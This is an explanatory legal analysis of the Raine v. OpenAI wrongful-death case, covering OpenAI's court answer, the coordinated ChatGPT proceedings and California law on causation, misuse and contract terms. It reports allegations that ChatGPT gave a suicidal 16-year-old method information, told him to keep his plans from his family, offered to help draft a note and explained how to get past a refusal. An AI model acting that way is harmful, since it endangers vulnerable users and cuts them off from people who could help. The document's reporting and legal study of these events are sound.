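# OpenAI's defense in the Raine wrongful-death lawsuit: the November 2025 court answer and blog post

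## The lawsuit, OpenAI's answer and where the case stands

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in August 2025 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and they hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It set out its defense on 25 November 2025 in a court filing called an answer and in a blog post, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). A year later, there is no public sign that any court has ruled on that defense.

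### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam lived in Orange County, California, with his parents and three siblings. In testimony for a US Senate Judiciary hearing in September 2025, Raine and Raine (2025) said they should have spent that summer helping him prepare for his junior year of high school and get his driver's license.

Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025), which opened the case, gives the fullest public account of how Adam used ChatGPT and quotes his chat logs at length. OpenAI objects that the quotations are selective. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork in geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish grammar. He also asked about universities, careers and California's rules for teenage drivers, and by November about his hobbies. Late that fall he started writing about loneliness and anxiety, and in December about suicide. He paid for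 a ChatGPT Plus subscription from at least January 2025. His chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

His parents allege that over the next few months ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, affirmed his despair and discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged many of his messages for self-harm but that no safeguard ended the conversations.

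### The complaint of 26 August 2025

The suit, case number CGC-25-628528, was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines sue for themselves and as Adam's "successors-in-interest", the people who take over legal claims he would have had. They name three OpenAI companies: the nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that runs ChatGPT and the one that owns the underlying technology. They also sue Altman personally, accusing him of rushing GPT-4o to market over the objections of safety staff. The remaining defendants are up to ten employees and ten investors whose names the Raines did not yet know.

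The complaint contains seven causes of action, meaning separate legal grounds for relief:

1. Strict product liability for defective design. The Raines argue that GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that its risks outweighed its benefits. Strict liability does not require them to show that OpenAI was careless.
2. Strict product liability for failure to warn. On this claim OpenAI knew, or could have known, of dangers such as psychological dependency and did not tell users or parents.
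3. Negligent design, which does turn on carelessness: a reasonable company would have built the product differently.
4. Negligent failure to warn, on the same footing.
5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Raines point to the state's criminal ban on aiding a suicide and to its licensing rules for psychotherapists. This claim runs against the companies only.
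6. Wrongful death, for what the parents themselves lost.
7. A survival action, for the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, including for his suffering before he died.

The first two claims depend on ChatGPT being a product in the legal sense, so the Raines' lawyers hedged by calling it "a mass-market product and/or product-like software".

The Raines ask for compensation in amounts to be set at trial, repayment of Adam's subscription fees, and punitive damages. They also want an injunction requiring age verification, parental consent for minors, refusals that users cannot get around when they ask about suicide methods, an automatic end to conversations about such methods, and notice to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. An independent monitor would audit OpenAI every quarter. Elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines ask for the deletion of models and training data built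 from conversations with Adam and other minors without appropriate safeguards.

### What the amended complaint added

The parents' lawyers filed Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The main addition concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. The Raines now allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide and self-harm twice before Adam died, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. They also added criticism of what OpenAI did after they sued. They call its new parental controls superficial and fault Altman for announcing on 14 October 2025 that OpenAI could safely relax restrictions it had adopted over mental health concerns.

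It is less clear than the publicity suggested whether this changed the case from carelessness to intent. *News Alert* (2025), a one-page sheet from the plaintiffs' side, announced a shift "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky (2025), in TIME, attributed this view to the family's lawyers and added that the shift could raise the damages.

The October amended complaint has the same seven causes of action as the original, and none is an intentional tort such as battery or intentional infliction of emotional distress. In August the Raines had already blamed "deliberate design choices" and accused Altman of deliberately bypassing safety protocols. In October they added the allegation that OpenAI knowingly removed a safeguard. They say it did so with "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, which means seeing a danger and going ahead anyway. They do not allege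 that OpenAI wanted Adam to come to harm. Under California law, conscious disregard can be enough for punitive damages if the conduct is also despicable and the proof is clear and convincing, so the new allegations mostly affect how much a jury might award.

### What an answer is

An answer is the defendant's formal response to a complaint. It contains denials and, usually, a list of affirmative defenses. Lawyers write it, and it is not evidence, so each side still has to prove what it asserts.

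In California, a defendant can deny every allegation in one sentence if the plaintiff has not sworn to the complaint. Lawyers call this a general denial, and its wording is close to standard. In an unrelated California suit in 2026, for example, the game studio Obsidian Entertainment denied "generally and specifically, each and every allegation". A general denial does not include the defendant's account of what happened, and it leaves the plaintiff to prove the whole case.

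An affirmative defense introduces a new reason why the defendant should not be liable, or should pay less, even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. The defendant normally has to prove it. If a cyclist sues a driver over a collision, "I did not hit you" is a denial, while "you ran a red light" and "you sued too late" are affirmative defenses.

The driver may plead all three, although the first is hard to reconcile with the second. Courts allow defenses in the alternative, so a defendant can rely on one if another fails. Defendants have good reason to list many defenses, because a court may treat any that the answer omits as waived. They also have to file the answer before they can use discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, to learn which defenses the facts support. A long list is therefore normal, and a defense on it may never reach a jury.

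### OpenAI's defenses

Public knowledge of OpenAI's answer rests on press reports that quote or summarize it. These vary in quality. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), from a legal news service that supplied the filing to its subscribers, quotes it directly but puts Adam's death in the wrong year. For several of the legal defenses the available account is a summary by a news aggregator, Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, which is weaker evidence of how OpenAI worded them. Put together, the reports give this list:

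- OpenAI and Altman deny the Raines' allegations generally and ask the court to dismiss the case, according to Particle.
- OpenAI argues that Adam's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", in words that Carrier Management (2025) quotes.
- It argues that Adam had significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he first used ChatGPT, as he himself told the chatbot.
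- It argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- It argues that, by Adam's own account in the chats, people he reached out to for help ignored him.
- It pleads misuse, which in product liability means use that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen.
- It argues that Adam broke the terms of use, OpenAI's contract with ChatGPT users, under which minors need a parent's consent and nobody may use the service for self-harm.
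- It pleads comparative fault, the rule that divides responsibility for a harm by percentage and reduces damages to match.
- It invokes Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for information provided by others.

These defenses work in different ways. The claim that ChatGPT did not cause the death is a denial, whatever heading it appears under, because the Raines must prove causation. Under California's usual test, they must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death, meaning that it contributed more than trivially, though it need not be the only cause. Section 230, if it applied, would defeat the claims it covers even if every fact the Raines allege were true. Comparative fault would only reduce the damages OpenAI owed.

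The misuse defense, which drew most of the headlines, is an example of pleading in the alternative. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes the core of it, a list that includes "misuse", "unauthorized use" and "improper use". The sentence opens with a condition, which Futurism quotes, citing NBC News: "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that if a jury finds otherwise, Adam's misuse was also a cause.

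### Coordination and the state of the case in December 2026

Other suits followed the Raines', and a court is now unlikely to first test OpenAI's defense in their case alone. In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven later cases petitioned to coordinate them with the Raine case, under California's procedure for putting similar cases from several counties before one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, sorts the eight cases based on the petitioners' own motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, including two minors, one of whom was Adam Raine.

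OpenAI and Altman filed a brief supporting the petition. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the petition, had helped to bring the Raines' original complaint, but its name does not appear on the amended one.

Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). By then four more cases had joined, making twelve. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen after the hearing. The thirteenth was probably Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had no information that the petitioners had given proper notice of it. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, then ordered the coordination, according to Tech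 Justice Law's *Case Update*. The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), is in San Francisco.

The coordinated suits share a judge and much of the preparation for trial, but they are not a class action, and each family keeps its own claim and facts. In the memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, the petitioners wrote that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all eight of the original cases, and that appellate courts had so far given little guidance. A ruling on Section 230, for example, could therefore affect the other families' cases as well as the Raines'.

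Murphy also stayed, or paused, all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. The parties still had to talk in good faith about unfinished exchanges of evidence, but nobody could file a discovery motion or proceed with a challenge to the pleadings, which is the usual way to get an early ruling on whether a claim or defense is legally sound. Murphy took OpenAI's own motion for a stay, due for hearing on 19 February, off the calendar as moot.

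Judge Ethan P. Schulman now handles the coordinated cases. Murphy's stay ended by its own terms when a coordination judge was appointed. In an order reported on 4 August 2026, Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lawyers' joint proposal for a leadership team of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), he warned that he would reorganize the team if its members failed to cooperate. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, so the docket may keep growing.

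As of early December 2026, no ruling on any of OpenAI's defenses, settlement with the Raines or trial date has been publicly reported. The latest reported step in the coordinated proceeding is Schulman's August order, which concerns only who speaks for the plaintiffs.

Other courts have come closer to the subject but have not settled it. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the question was whether a federal court should step aside for the overlapping state cases. An earlier ruling in a suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, did address a defense on its merits, though it does not bind Schulman. The judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's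 output and let most of the family's claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government reported on the day the Raines sued.

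## The argument that ChatGPT did not cause the death

Most of the Raines' claims fail if ChatGPT did not contribute to Adam's death, and this is OpenAI's first line of defense. OpenAI bases it on what it calls a "full reading of his chat history", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The reasoning has five premises:

1. ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
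2. He had risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.
3. In the weeks before his death he had asked people around him for help, and they had ignored him.
4. He had looked for information about suicide elsewhere.
5. He had increased his dose of a medication that carries a warning about suicide.

All five claims could be true even if ChatGPT contributed to the death. They all come from the chats. Adam told ChatGPT about his history, his family and his medication, so when OpenAI relies on those messages, it also shows how much information about his condition its own systems held. Outsiders can check little of this because OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal.

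### Counting the warnings

The Raines do not deny that ChatGPT gave warnings. They write in their amended complaint that it sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" to its answers, and that it answered Adam's explicit statements of intent with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". The two sides disagree about how often ChatGPT gave these warnings and what else it said with them.

The Washington Post published a second count, of 74 suicide warnings, on 27 December 2025. Storyboard18, an Indian news site that summarized the article, describes them as alerts advising Adam to contact the national crisis line, issued between December and April. It is not quite clear who counted them. Mukesh (2025), in *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*, writes that the family's lawyers gave the Post Adam's account data. But the Post itself, as quoted on a blog by Currier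 (2025), wrote that the lawyers "shared analysis of Adam's account". Either way, the material came from the family's side of the case.

| Count | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Times ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people | OpenAI, in its answer |
| 74 | Suicide hotline warnings, December to April | The Washington Post, using material from the family's lawyers |
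| 213 | Mentions of suicide by Adam | The Raines, in their complaint |
| 1,275 | Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | The Raines, in their complaint |
| 377 | Messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm | The Raines, in their complaint |

OpenAI's figure of "more than 100" is compatible with the Post's 74, because OpenAI's count includes suggestions to talk to someone Adam trusted, while the Post's apparently covers only hotline warnings.

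The counts of warnings and flagged messages do not show how many flagged messages ChatGPT ignored. The Post's 74 warnings equal about a fifth of the 377 flagged messages, and OpenAI's 100 equal about a quarter, but one warning could answer a run of flagged messages. The Raines also do not specify whether the 377 include ChatGPT's own messages as well as Adam's. The periods may differ too. The Post's count starts in December, the Raines describe monitoring from September, and press accounts of OpenAI's filing give no dates for its 100. The mismatch is probably small, since by the Raines' account Adam first wrote about suicide in December.

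The flags are a poor measure of danger. According to Raine and Raine, OpenAI's software gave 181 of the 377 messages a self-harm score above 50%, and only 23 a score above 90%. The 74 warnings would be about two-fifths of the 181. The Raines also allege that the software gave a score of 0% to the last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died. The flags do show an increase, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

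The Raines emphasize that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. Some of that gap has an innocent explanation. ChatGPT usually writes more than its users do, and a referral to the national crisis line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, can count as a mention because of the line's name. But even 100 referrals would account for only a small part of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions.

Reports also differ on how long Adam used ChatGPT. The Raines say he used it regularly from September 2024 to 11 April 2025, about seven months. Some coverage of OpenAI's filing puts it at about nine months, which would mean he started in July 2024. Both figures could be right if he used it occasionally before September, though the longer one may be a mistake. The discrepancy matters little for the warnings, because nearly all of them would fall in the last four or five months.

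### What came with the warnings

The Raines' main reply to the 100 referrals is that the same conversations contained encouragement and practical help. They say Adam repeatedly asked about a method and ChatGPT gave detailed information, sometimes with a crisis resource, then continued when he asked for more. The day after the Raines sued, Fortune (2025) summarized their complaint as saying that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

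The allegations also undercut OpenAI's point about trusted people. On 27 March 2025, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. By the Raines' account, ChatGPT urged him not to. The New York Times reported in August 2025, in an article reprinted by the Oman Observer, that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to tell someone but deterred him at key moments.

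The full transcripts may well contain many better replies that could put these in context, but 100 referrals do not make up for a message that told a suicidal teenager to keep his plans from his family.

Several specialists doubt that referrals do much on their own. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that mentioning a hotline while the conversation continues does not interrupt the harm (Tuquero, 2025). Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who has studied how well chatbots judge responses to suicidal thoughts, said in the New York Times report (also carried by the AI Incident Database) that chatbots could be "an incredible resource for kids" but are "really stupid" at recognizing when to pass a child on to someone with more expertise.

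Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes a statement to CNBC in which Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, accused OpenAI of ignoring "all of the damning facts" the family had put forward. He also said OpenAI and Altman have no explanation for Adam's final hours. His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and that it "gave him a last pep talk".

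According to the amended complaint, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph in the early hours of 11 April and asked whether what it showed could kill a person. ChatGPT answered the technical question and acknowledged what he was really asking. It then wrote that he wanted to die because he was tired, not because he was weak. His mother found him a few hours later. The complaint's excerpts from this exchange contain an offer to talk but no hotline referral. The family's lawyers shortened several of the messages, so the full text may contain one.

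The lawyers also cite an offer by ChatGPT to help write a suicide note, but the amended complaint gives two different dates for it. The introduction puts it five days before the death, while the detailed account puts it in the early morning of 10 April, about a day before.

OpenAI's first premise is weakest on the last conversation, because a total for several months cannot be used to determine what happened in a single conversation. That does not mean the last conversation caused the death. Adam might have gone ahead without it, as OpenAI's other premises are meant to suggest.

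### Risk that came before ChatGPT

The Raines' complaint supports OpenAI on the second premise. It quotes Adam writing, the day before he died, that he had been suicidal "since I was like 11", or for about five years. Matthew Raine told the Senate that he and Adam's mother "had no idea Adam was suicidal", and that Adam had been optimistic about his plans until his final weeks. Both accounts can be true, since teenagers often hide such thoughts. But what Adam wrote about his past in the middle of a crisis is weak evidence of how serious his earlier thoughts were.

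Prior risk explains why Adam was vulnerable better than it explains why he died in April 2025. In December he told ChatGPT that he never acted on intrusive thoughts. The Raines describe four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, by which time he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. They take this as evidence that the chatbot made him worse, but he may have been getting worse for other reasons and turned to ChatGPT more as a result. Flagged messages would rise in both cases, so the counts cannot show which explanation is right.

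OpenAI's other premises are weaker. Adam's statement that people had ignored him is evidence of how he felt, not of what they noticed. OpenAI's filing, quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, also refers to others' failure to respond to his "obvious signs of distress". That is awkward for OpenAI because ChatGPT was receiving far more explicit signs. The claim that he looked for information elsewhere is stronger because it suggests that he could have learned the same things without ChatGPT, but it does not answer the allegations that ChatGPT encouraged him and told him to keep quiet.

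The warning on the medication's label describes a risk across many patients. If the drug was an antidepressant, the evidence behind the warning is modest. In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration pooled trials in children and adolescents and found that about 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on a placebo, and that none died by suicide. An expert witness could reasonably consider a recent increase in dose, but it cannot show that the drug, rather than the chatbot, led to Adam's death.

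Clinicians are generally wary of naming a single cause for a suicide. CE Report's *‘Suicide coach’* quotes Scott Wallace, a Canadian specialist in digital mental health, as saying that suicidal thoughts "don't start in a chat window" and come from a mix of biology, psychology, relationships and stress. He added that the Raine case shows how a chatbot can reinforce a vulnerable person's despair.

Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specializes in suicide, takes a similar view in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). She counts 11 suicides that public reports had linked to chatbots since March 2023, and stresses that "linked to" does not mean "caused by". About 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, so some would die even if it always responded well. She compares this with therapy. In one study, roughly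 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the previous week, and those deaths alone do not show that the professional did anything wrong. She also describes people who credit ChatGPT with keeping them alive.

Freedenthal does not think this excuses a company whose product is reckless or negligent. Her argument is a good reason not to infer causation from the number of deaths among users, but it is less relevant when the family can point to particular messages. She says a chatbot should never give advice on suicide methods or confirm that life is not worth living, and the Raines accuse ChatGPT of doing both.

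### The substantial-factor test

California law does not require the Raines to prove that the death had a single cause. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims of this kind will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

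Under the state's standard jury instructions, jurors decide whether a reasonable person would consider the conduct to have contributed to the harm. A defendant whose conduct meets this test cannot avoid liability just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. The Raines therefore do not have to prove that Adam was well before he used ChatGPT, only that ChatGPT's defects or OpenAI's carelessness more likely than not contributed to his death.

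The California Supreme Court adopted this wording for negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), which concerned a child's drowning. It rejected an older instruction on "proximate cause" partly because jurors tended to look for whatever was nearest to the harm in time or space. By that reasoning, Wade-Scott's point that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to is not enough by itself to prove causation, and OpenAI cannot win just by pointing out that the final act was Adam's.

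In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. This limit on the test helps OpenAI, because Adam's prior suicidal thoughts and other sources of information make it more plausible that he would have died anyway.

The Raines are suing over particular faults in ChatGPT, so the jury would have to imagine Adam using a version that refused to discuss methods, ended the conversations or alerted his parents, rather than not using ChatGPT at all. Matthew Raine's remark that his son "needed an immediate, 72-hour whole intervention", which The Independent reports, is in effect an argument about this alternative. The argument is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened, and both sides will probably need expert witnesses.

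California also holds defendants liable for the harm they cause even when a less vulnerable person would not have suffered it. A careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if a healthier person would only have been bruised. If ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, OpenAI cannot avoid liability by showing that a less vulnerable teenager would have survived the same conversations. The Raines must still prove that ChatGPT contributed.

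Adam Raine's prior suicide risk could still reduce the damages OpenAI pays. In a wrongful-death claim, the jury considers how long the person would probably have lived. In the survival action, it would have to separate the distress he already had from any that ChatGPT added.

### When suicide breaks the chain

OpenAI has a further legal argument available, whether or not it relies on it at trial. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and a death. The leading California decision is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a state appeals court distinguished three situations:

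- The defendant carelessly caused mental distress, but the person understood what suicide meant and could have chosen not to go through with it. The chain is broken and the defendant is not liable for the death.
- The defendant carelessly caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The defendant can be liable.
- The defendant meant to cause serious distress, and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The defendant can be liable even without an uncontrollable impulse.

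The third route looks difficult for the Raines, who allege conscious disregard for users' safety but not an intention to make Adam suffer. On the second, OpenAI could point to the weeks of planning in the chats as evidence that he was in control. The family could answer that he was 16 and in a rapidly worsening crisis. They could also note that one of ChatGPT's last messages refers to an August date he had set for his death, nearly four months after he actually died. The quoted messages do not show why the timing changed.

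If Adam was already ill, it is harder under this test for the Raines to show that ChatGPT caused his illness, but also harder for OpenAI to argue that his death was a free and deliberate choice.

*Tate* also differs from this case because it concerns defendants who caused someone's distress, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT helped with the suicide itself. The decision does not settle how the rule applies to strict product liability, the basis of the Raines' first two claims.

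A separate line of cases covers defendants whose job includes preventing suicide. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable when a patient it knew to be suicidal killed himself. It makes little sense to treat a suicide as an unexpected intervening cause when the defendant had a duty to guard against it. The Raines would want OpenAI placed in this category, given what its software flagged.

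OpenAI would probably answer with *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the same court held that church counselors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide, even though they knew he was at risk. That decision is about duty, which comes before causation, and the counselors' alleged fault was mainly failing to refer him to a professional. A court could treat the claim that ChatGPT actively helped Adam differently.

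Any answer on causation may take years. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court that the number of suits over ChatGPT could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

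## The arguments from misuse, terms of use and Section 230

OpenAI makes three arguments for paying less, or nothing, even if a jury finds that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death: that he misused ChatGPT, that he broke his contract with the company, and that Section 230 bars the suit.

News coverage often treated the misuse and terms-of-use arguments as one. Futurism reported that OpenAI accused Adam of using ChatGPT "incorrectly" and breaking its terms of service, and called this "a shocking argument". But misuse depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, while breach of contract depends on what Adam agreed to. A company that bans a use has usually foreseen it, so relying on the ban can weaken the misuse argument.

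### Misuse as a complete defense

OpenAI's fallback argument is that even if ChatGPT was a cause, Adam's misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part" (quoted by TechSpot). California law treats misuse that is the sole cause of a harm very differently from misuse that is only a partial cause.

Misuse defeats a strict product liability claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm. Under number 1245 of the state's standard civil jury instructions, in a version that the Judicial Council of California (2013) drafted, the defendant must prove that:

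1. someone misused or modified the product after it left the defendant's possession; and
2. the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause.

CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a guide for insurance claims handlers, gives the same rule. The Raines must first meet a smaller burden. According to the notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, they must produce evidence that Adam was harmed while using ChatGPT in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.

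The possession requirement suits goods that a company no longer controls once it sells them, such as ladders. ChatGPT never left OpenAI's possession, because it ran on the company's servers and OpenAI could change the model or close the account at any time. A judge could adapt the wording, but OpenAI has a weaker excuse than a manufacturer that no longer controls its product.

Proving that the use was unforeseeable would be even harder. The Judicial Council of California cites rulings for and against manufacturers. In *Perez v. VAS S.p.A.* (2010), an appeals court upheld a decision for the maker of an industrial rewinding machine because a worker's misuse of it was extreme. In *Chavez v. Glock, Inc.* (2012), the court held that the injured man's failure to store his pistol safely did not clear the manufacturer as a matter of law, even if that failure was a crime. It also held that the jury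 decides foreseeability unless the undisputed facts leave no room for reasonable disagreement.

Under *Torres v. Xomox Corp.* (1996), another of the cited cases, the defendant must have been able to foresee the risk of harm, but not the particular act that led to it. OpenAI therefore needed to foresee only that a distressed user might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and come to harm, not Adam's exact conduct. There is strong evidence that it did. Before Adam died, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited self-harm, its Model Spec had instructions for conversations with suicidal users, and its software was scanning for self-harm. By his parents' count, the software flagged 377 messages in his conversations.

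The existence of the scanner matters more to the design claims than the flags do. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, before Adam was a regular user, so his flagged messages cannot show what the company foresaw when it designed the model. But building a self-harm detector shows that OpenAI could imagine people using the model to discuss self-harm. The flags are more relevant to the negligence claims, because OpenAI kept providing the service as they accumulated.

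OpenAI's better argument is that Adam broke a rule against bypassing its safeguards, as Gizmodo reports. A user who deliberately gets around a protection is harder to plan for than one who confides in a chatbot. But OpenAI had foreseen bypassing too, or it would not have written the rule. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT told Adam how to get past a refusal. If they prove that, a jury is unlikely to find his conduct "highly extraordinary".

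OpenAI is making a related argument in a Florida suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be difficult to make about Adam, who by his family's account repeatedly told ChatGPT what he intended.

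### Splitting the fault

Misuse is more likely to help OpenAI as a partial defense. If Adam's conduct was one of several causes, comparative fault applies. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), OpenAI would have to prove that he was negligent and that his negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

California reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault, but it does not bar the claim even if that person was mostly to blame. If a jury set damages at $10 million and assigned 70% of the fault to OpenAI and 30% to Adam, OpenAI would pay $7 million. If the shares were reversed, it would pay $3 million.

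OpenAI also says that people around Adam ignored his distress, so the jury could assign the 30% to someone else, which would change what OpenAI owes. In California, a defendant who shares fault with others may have to pay all of the economic losses, such as funeral costs, but only its own share of the rest, such as the loss of a son's companionship. If $1 million of the $10 million were economic, OpenAI would owe that million plus 70% of the other nine, or $7.3 million. If the jury found a parent partly at fault, that parent would recover less.

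A jury might not assign Adam much fault, or any. California judges a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, and "negligent" is an odd word for the actions of a suicidal 16-year-old. His family's lawyers would also argue that OpenAI cannot fairly blame him for the danger its safeguards were meant to address. OpenAI could reply that he understood the warnings and chose to evade them.

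### The terms of use

OpenAI's contract argument is based mainly on its rules about parental consent, self-harm and bypassing safeguards. TechSpot reports that the filing also cites a provision under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information".

A person can break a contract without misusing a product. Suppose a driver takes a rental car onto a dirt road, against the rental agreement, and the brakes fail because of a bad design. The driver has broken a promise to the rental company, but the brakes were still defective, and any carmaker knows that people drive on dirt roads. Likewise, Adam's breach of OpenAI's rules would not show that ChatGPT was safe or that his use was unforeseeable. OpenAI would need to connect each breach to his death.

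OpenAI would have difficulty linking a breach of its parental consent rule to Adam Raine's death. It would have to argue that his parents, if asked, would have refused or watched him more closely. They might have, but the family faults OpenAI for not verifying ages or requiring proof of consent, and a consent rule is a weak safeguard if nobody enforces it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation", but this version took effect on 29 October 2025, more than six months after Adam died, so he could not have broken it. An older version, copied on WiredWhite's website, prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave promoting suicide as an example. The general ban is broad enough for OpenAI's argument, but the example fits less well because a teenager who confides that he wants to die is not promoting suicide.

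The clause on reliance has helped OpenAI in a different kind of case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a defamation suit that OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable person would take its output as fact. The Raines' main complaint, however, is that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him information he could use, not that it told him something false. A warning to check facts elsewhere does not address the encouragement or the usable information.

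### Limits on liability

OpenAI's terms at the time also capped its liability to a user at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so four payments from January to April would total $80, and the cap would be $100.

A court is very unlikely to hold the Raines to OpenAI's cap on its liability. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer's contractual limits on its liability had no effect on a strict liability claim. A state statute, Civil Code section 1668, also voids contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud, willful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. Vanlaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025), the same court unanimously applied that statute to contracts that only limit the damages for willful injury, as Horvitz & Levy's *Contractually limiting damages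 for willful injury is not allowed* (2025) explains. The parties could still dispute whether "conscious disregard", which the Raines allege, amounts to willful injury. The cap is most likely to hold against the ordinary negligence claims.

### Whether the terms bind a minor

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), which took effect on 11 December 2024, applied to anyone who used the service: "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." In California a minor can make a contract but can also disaffirm it, or cancel it because of age, until turning 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs or personal representative can disaffirm it instead, under section 6710 in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code* (2025). FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code* (2026) sets out an exception for contracts to pay for necessities, but it covers only minors who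 are not in the care of a parent or guardian able to provide for them. The exception would not cover a chatbot subscription for a boy living at home.

The nearest precedent is *J.R. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2024), in which a minor who had clicked to accept the user agreement for the video game Apex Legends sued over its in-game purchases. Electronic Arts tried to send the case to private arbitration, as the agreement required. The boy declared that he disaffirmed "the entirety of any" agreement he had accepted through his account. The California Court of Appeal held that this canceled the whole agreement, including the arbitration clause, and that he did not need to use special wording.

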